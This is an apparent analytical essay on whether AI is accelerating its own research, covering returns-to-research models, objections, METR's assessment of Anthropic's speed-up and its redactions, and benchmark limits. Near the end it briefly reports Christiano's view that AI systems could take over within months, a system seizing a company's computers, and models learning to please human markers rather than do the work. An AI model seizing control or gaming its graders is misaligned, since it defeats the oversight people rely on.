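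*A* = *I*ʳ

Researchers must multiply their total effort by 2^(1/*r*) to double the efficiency of the software, *A*. That factor is 2 if *r* is 1, 1.64 if *r* is 1.4, and 2.69 if *r* is 0.7. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort accumulates at rate *A*. After each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, but the AI researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the last. That is 0.82 times as long if *r* is 1.4, and 1.35 times as long if *r* is 0.7.

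| *r* | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If *r* is 1.4, the infinitely many doublings that remain all happen within five months of the tenth. AI also keeps improving forever if *r* is 0.7, but more and more slowly. The threshold is 1, and a fairly small difference on either side of it determines whether the transformation happens within three years or takes a generation.

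The model leaves out two constraints on research. AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and some experiments take a long time however clever the researcher is. The model also holds *r* constant, though software must eventually reach some physical or mathematical limit. Finally, it allows doublings to become implausibly short. When *r* is 1.4, the twentieth doubling takes about four days, while training a large AI model takes weeks or months.

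Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concentrates on this last problem. He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. This makes a mathematical singularity harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But Ord also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite. The difference between this and a singularity would matter little to people living through it. If every generation took exactly a month, and the first doubled AI's ability, the next tripled it, the next quadrupled it, and so on, ability would be finite on every date but would grow more than three-million-fold in nine months.

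### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that fast growth often stops. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. Because sustained growth of this kind is unusual, he thinks people who predict it need very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to slow down.

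Thorstad first argues that good ideas tend to get harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

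He is probably right that AI research will get harder, but the model above already includes this. Even when *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes 64 per cent more work than the last, and growth still accelerates because the researchers have become twice as fast. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about progress in general, which can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if people can do more work in parallel and reuse what others have learned, as writing and printing allowed them to.

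Thorstad's own example of Moore's Law shows that ideas can get much harder to find and still leave the returns high enough for an explosion, if the product can do the research. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research increased eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5, far above the threshold. Chip research did not explode, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research.

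Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can run at most ten times as fast. That limit is not very reassuring, because research at that speed would make a decade of progress in a year. The objection is stronger if the part that cannot go faster is large. In AI research, that part might be experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to the final training of its models. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

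How much they would wait depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham's paper, which they co-authored, describes the findings as inconclusive.

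Bottlenecks can also cut an intelligence explosion short. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and progress stops until AI can help with the other process too. A shortage of training chips could have a similar effect, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large models, and more progress of that kind may be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and that AI working with a fixed supply might look for algorithms that need fewer. The supply could also grow, since better AI brings in money to buy more chips, although that loop is slower.

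Physical limits are harder to dispute. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to think that any explosion would end, but weaker reasons to think it would end before AI far surpassed people, since nobody knows how far above human intelligence the limits lie. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence seems far below the most that physics allows. An explosion in software could also happen on existing chips, although some software is close to its own limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

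Thorstad also argues that adding resources brings weak returns. Exponential increases in computing power have led to only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and predicting how proteins fold. He adds that if intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is hard to believe.

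Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so when the rating rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, but the argument for an explosion requires only an estimate of how much more AI research gets done when the software improves.

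Thorstad's worry still applies in that form, and there is some evidence for it. Researchers at METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but had almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at first, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. If AI researchers behave like this in general, doubling their number will produce far less than double the discoveries. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, and better agents may find what these missed.

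These objections mainly show that Chalmers and Bostrom had the burden of proving that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement, and did not meet it. The objections do not show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do. A sceptic who claims that an explosion will not happen needs evidence that the returns are low.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 as a rough guess. For efficiency, they rely on a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. For effort, they use estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

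Other researchers have reached very different figures for software efficiency. The table shows the value of *r* that each figure implies if research effort triples every year. "Pretraining" is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| What researchers estimated | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
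| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before, and at the top it would take about 30 per cent less time. The estimates for all stages are more relevant because much recent progress has come after pretraining, and both are above 1. But one is almost three times the other, and laboratories have published little about how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024. The figures for effort are only slightly more reliable. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and if effort had only doubled each year, every value of *r* in the table would be about 60 per cent higher.

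A 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examines whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in software. Like an earlier study led by Ege Erdil, it draws on the history of progress in software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite both for the finding that software progress has not historically been enough to sustain its own acceleration without an additional feedback loop. This is unsurprising, because people did the research, and better software did not produce more people. Automated research would add the missing loop, so steady progress under human researchers does not show that progress would stay steady once AI does the research.

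The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an explosion. Their essay *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) compares AI progress with research spending. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

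The growing amount of research needed for each doubling of software efficiency is good evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns alone do not put *r* below 1. If a laboratory triples its research every year and its software becomes three times as efficient every year, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, yet *r* is exactly 1. To establish that an explosion would fizzle out, Garicano and Imas would have to show that the research needed for each doubling rises faster than AI's contribution to research would rise once AI was doing the work.

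### The strength of the whole loop

The threshold of 1 applies to *r* only if AI does all the research and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research it does. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and eight co-authors therefore ask more generally whether each improvement in AI adds enough research to make the next one arrive at least as quickly, with no growth in staff or chips. If progress gets faster under those conditions, they call it a self-sustaining acceleration.

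They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- the returns to research, *r*, which they put at about 1;
- how much more research a laboratory gets done for each extra point on the index, which they consider almost unknown;
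- how much more capable AI becomes as its software gets more efficient, which they put at about 6.5, so that doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points.

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. Since *r* is about 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. For the product to reach 1, the 4.5 points that each doubling adds to the index must therefore roughly double the amount of research, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

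The economists then roughly calculate what AI has added so far. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and even 9 per cent is below the threshold. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would bring only about 48 per cent more research, but the next doubling would need 100 per cent more. Each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, much as in the earlier example where *r* was 0.7.

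This calculation rests on the strong assumption that human researchers, AI researchers and the chips for experiments can be combined into a single quantity of "research effort". This lets the economists use the history of human research to predict what AI research would achieve. If AI turns out to be good at small optimisations but bad at finding new approaches, like the agents that worked on NanoGPT, a unit of AI effort will achieve less than a unit of human effort did, and the real feedback loop will be weaker than in the model.

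The 9 per cent figure may also be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and AI's usefulness to researchers has been rising. If the engineers' productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level over the latest 4.5 points, the recent rate would be about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. The economists accept that the rate is probably increasing, so their result describes the recent past better than it predicts the next few years. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

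Other estimates differ widely. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Tadepalli's estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, is much closer to the threshold. In his model, greater ability lets AI take over more kinds of research task, and greater efficiency lets it do more work on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other. He finds that ability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is borderline.

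Tadepalli then ran his model many times with values drawn from the plausible range for each quantity, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. The true probability could differ, since the model could be wrong in ways the runs do not cover. But the result means that current data on AI progress leave the question almost completely open, which seems a fairer summary than Good's "unquestionably" or any confident denial.

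### What would settle the dispute

Whether self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on the strength of the whole loop, which is how much extra research an improvement in AI makes possible divided by how much extra research the next improvement requires. Cunningham and colleagues think that measuring this ratio, and working out when it might pass 1, is arguably the most important empirical task in this area. People who agree about everything else can disagree about an explosion because some estimate the ratio to be above 1 and others below it.

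How much research the next improvement requires depends on *r*, which is hard to estimate mainly because the data on software efficiency are poor. Tadepalli attributes 45 per cent of his uncertainty about an explosion to this problem. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024 and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI that does research.

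The extra research that better AI makes possible is harder to measure, because engineers' own sense of how much faster they work is unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial. A laboratory could give some research teams a new model and leave others with the previous one, hold each team's supply of chips fixed, and compare their progress over several months. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was still near 9 per cent or had moved towards 15.

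## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Zvi reports that many people moved their timelines earlier in response. But the claim that AI is speeding up its own development can mean several things, and METR's evidence supports only some of them.

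### From faster coding to faster progress

AI can write much of a laboratory's code without making its researchers much more productive, and even if they do become more productive, the laboratory's models may not improve much faster. A separate claim is that AI does research unaided, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a researcher spends half of each week writing code and AI makes her eight times as fast at it, a week's work takes her 56 per cent of a week, so she gets a little less than twice as much done. The gain could be larger if she uses the spare time to test ideas she would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled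 researchers' output under any standard economic model. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and that the code is no wordier, which is doubtful now that long programs take so little effort to write. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

A laboratory's progress depends on more than the speed of its researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster each researcher would have to work for the laboratory's pace to double. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and researchers find better algorithms. If each contributes half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Finding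 better algorithms also requires chips for experiments. If chips and researchers matter equally, and the supply of chips stays on its old trend, the researchers' speed has to rise ninefold (three squared).

The table applies the same simple model to several sizes of gain.

| How many times as fast researchers work | Algorithmic progress | Whole laboratory's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
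| 4 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9 | 3× | 2× |
| 12 | 3.5× | 2.2× |

Cotra raises the ninefold figure to about tenfold, because a laboratory that moves faster also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, METR's conclusion implies that AI has changed work at Anthropic far more than "doubling" suggests.

AI does not need to work alone to speed up its own development, and so far it mostly doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March, AI agents completed 23 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46 per cent. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them, and OpenAI describes people as still central to the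 work. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although they saw "signs of life".

### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the period from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal records of algorithmic progress. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.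 One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

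The case that AI is already speeding up its own development depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. These models continue the steeper trend in improvement, which makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and then went on improving at its old rate. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue this.

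The confidence interval makes the result look more precise than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

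The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure may be misleading. METR could not tell which explanation was right.

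Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later acceleration look larger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of this acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while without any help from AI by copying what others have already shown to work.

METR weighed the benchmark result with everything else it saw and estimated "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed. The staff had initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress relies heavily on computing power for training. Their change of mind is some evidence that the unpublished data were persuasive.

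### Whether AI caused most of the acceleration

METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without the help of AI.

METR reached the 80 per cent figure by judgement, not by a formula. It first ruled out the most obvious rival explanation, saying it is confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training computing power faster than before. It then weighed AI against other causes, such as hiring, and judged that these probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest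 cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share, and Cotra notes that the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for its estimate.

The assessment's most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and someone who sets up an experiment twelve times as fast may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

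People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR (2025) ran in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so today's gains may be real, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether there is a gain. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

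Cotra finds it striking that a twelvefold gain is so close to the tenfold gain her calculation requires. But the match means little if the poll is unreliable, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives a good reason to think it is. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer and then became uncomfortable with them. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts the researchers would agree with that.

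OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Tadepalli converts both answers into a gain of about 1.3 times. The headcount figure is consistent with assuming that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size. On that assumption, agents worth 40 per cent of a team's headcount speed it up by a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. In the model Tadepalli uses, a gain of that size speeds up the whole laboratory by only 10 to 12 per cent.

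That is probably too low for Anthropic. By Tadepalli's account, the survey asked researchers to compare the best agents with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the result excludes whatever GPT-5.2 had added. The researchers also work for a different company, and most people find it hard to imagine trading away their colleagues. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, but this is weak evidence of the agents' value because the company pays for them. Tadepalli expects that the true gain was above 1.3, but not by much.

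His other objection is that Cotra's calculation assumes the computing power used for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental computing power. Tadepalli thinks it very unlikely that experimental computing power stayed on trend, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In the model he uses, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 24 per cent, even if AI helps no more than before. He therefore expects the extra computing power to have mattered about as much as AI's direct help.

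If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from buying more chips, it is weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion in software alone has begun, because such an explosion requires AI to speed up research on a fixed supply of chips. AI would still deserve some of the credit for the acceleration, since Anthropic would have bought the extra chips partly because AI had made its researchers more productive.

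Together, the 24 per cent from extra chips and the 12 per cent from AI's help would make progress roughly 1.4 times as fast, well short of METR's doubling. So if Tadepalli's low estimates are right, either Anthropic has accelerated less than METR believes or something else has contributed heavily. METR may have seen evidence that resolves his objection, but outsiders cannot check it. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, but much less safe to say it has nearly doubled the pace.

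### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could state where they depended on redacted material.

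Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. The safety argument has some force, since methods for faster AI research would be hard to take back once published. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material would help a competitor. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given how much Anthropic says is at stake.

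Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, which is the part of the case with the widest range of plausible answers, but they cannot check AI's share of the acceleration. They also cannot check METR's finding that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop progress in the next twelve months. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. This finding matters more for forecasts than any other in the assessment, and it has the least public evidence behind it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

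METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published estimates have been lower than METR's, though the gap has narrowed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

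The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but misleading. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

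Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card did not claim a doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that its figure, 1.9, is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The difference therefore comes mostly from the data, and both estimates share any faults in the index.

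A doubling would also have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Anthropic reaches when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, made in the same week as METR's assessment, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

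She may be right, but METR's figure does not quite establish it. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace in the earlier period. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, as METR suspects it may have been, it could have doubled its pace since then without doubling its fastest sustained pace. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

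### Benchmarks and real research

METR's best-known public measurement estimates how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. It cannot establish whether progress has sped up this year, because too few of the tasks are hard enough for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, twice the figure for a model released two months earlier, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

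Some forecasters get round this by inferring task lengths from capability indexes. Among the models METR has tested, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time has doubled with every rise of about five points on Epoch's index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

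Naam thinks estimates based on benchmarks are far too high for real work. Using OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, he finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Google's data give about nine minutes. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

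Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for that would still leave the benchmark estimates about three or four times too long. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate also makes AI look weaker than a lower threshold would. The same agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so they often manage long tasks but also fail at many short ones. In October, they succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

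Naam's figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI can already do research unaided, but much weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, because an AI assistant that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot its failures quickly. The figures come from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has not released comparable data.

They do expose a weakness in every benchmark, including those in Anthropic's index. A benchmark needs tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and Lee points out that much ordinary work has neither. People often have to decide what needs doing, and may disagree about whether someone did it well. When METR gave an AI agent some of the real software tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

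If AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, the index will exaggerate how much faster AI is improving in general. METR accepts this and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. It adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects, so the error could run either way. The bias may matter less for AI research, since much of the work is writing code and measuring whether a model has improved. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and the index does not measure whether AI has become better at that.

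Google DeepMind's recent progress is evidence that better AI has not yet become the main factor in how fast a laboratory improves. If it had, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli notes that he and others had stopped considering the company a serious contender because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using better internal models. DeepMind has since released models that compete with theirs, although its own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Its rivals may still have better unreleased models, but so far that has not kept DeepMind's released models from catching up with theirs.

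## Whether faster AI research would bring superintelligence and rapid change

Suppose AI keeps speeding up Anthropic's research until the company no longer needs human researchers. It would then have a superhuman AI researcher, but that system might still be worse than a good head teacher at turning round a failing school. Even an AI that beat experts at nearly everything would need time to change the world, because schools, courts and factories would have to start using it. Forecasts of a transformed world within a few years depend on AI moving quickly from research to nearly every other skill, and on institutions then adopting it quickly. Someone can expect one of these steps to be quick and still expect the other to take decades.

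### From AI research to everything else

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher from "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that a company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a higher standard for superintelligence, which must be *much* better than the best humans.

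In the group's model, TED-AI is just another milestone that AI researchers reach by doing more research. Tadepalli thinks much of the dispute about superintelligence concerns this assumption, and that METR's assessment of Anthropic has no bearing on it. People who expect superintelligence to take decades can accept everything METR found about AI research, because they usually think progress in other fields must wait for something a laboratory cannot produce alone, such as data on how other kinds of work turn out. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

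The reason to expect such a delay is how companies train their models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a person or program marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned good marks. This works best when marking is cheap, fast and accurate. If a computer can mark a piece of code in one minute, a thousand computers can mark 10,000 attempts in ten minutes. If the task is to improve a failing school, each attempt takes years, nobody will provide 10,000 schools for the attempts, and people will disagree about which ones succeeded. Human markers can judge work that a program cannot, but then the model learns to please the markers, which doesn't always mean doing the work well.

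Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects automated research to overcome the shortage of practice. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Patel predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) than exist now. That would help a great deal wherever somebody can write down what counts as success, but much less with the school, where the missing part is a way to score the model's work.

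A better reply is that people learn to run schools without 10,000 attempts, so some method of learning from scarce and messy experience must exist. A superhuman AI researcher would be better than anyone at looking for it. The method alone would not supply the experience, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might still need some years in the job. But once one copy had learned to run a school, every copy could have the skill, whereas each new head teacher has to learn it.

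On some tasks, AI may also be unable to do much better than the best humans. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast events such as elections much better than trained people do, because so much of the outcome is chance. Such limits would be a problem for the idea of AI that *far* exceeds people at virtually everything, but less of a problem for TED-AI, which only has to be better.

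Paul Christiano is a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Zvi reports that Christiano thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover would not necessarily require TED-AI. A system that was superhuman at hacking and AI research might seize control of a company's computers even if it was very bad at running a school. So even if Tadepalli's objection is right about superintelligence, it offers limited reassurance about safety.

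### The mathematics results of 2026

The year's results in mathematics are hard for sceptics to explain, because AI solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. But that success may not carry over to other subjects, where computers cannot check answers as completely. How much the results prove also depends on whether they are correct, and they have not all passed the same tests.

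Nobody has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is about as secure as an unread proof can be. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled Levent Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof itself. Those checkers are written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

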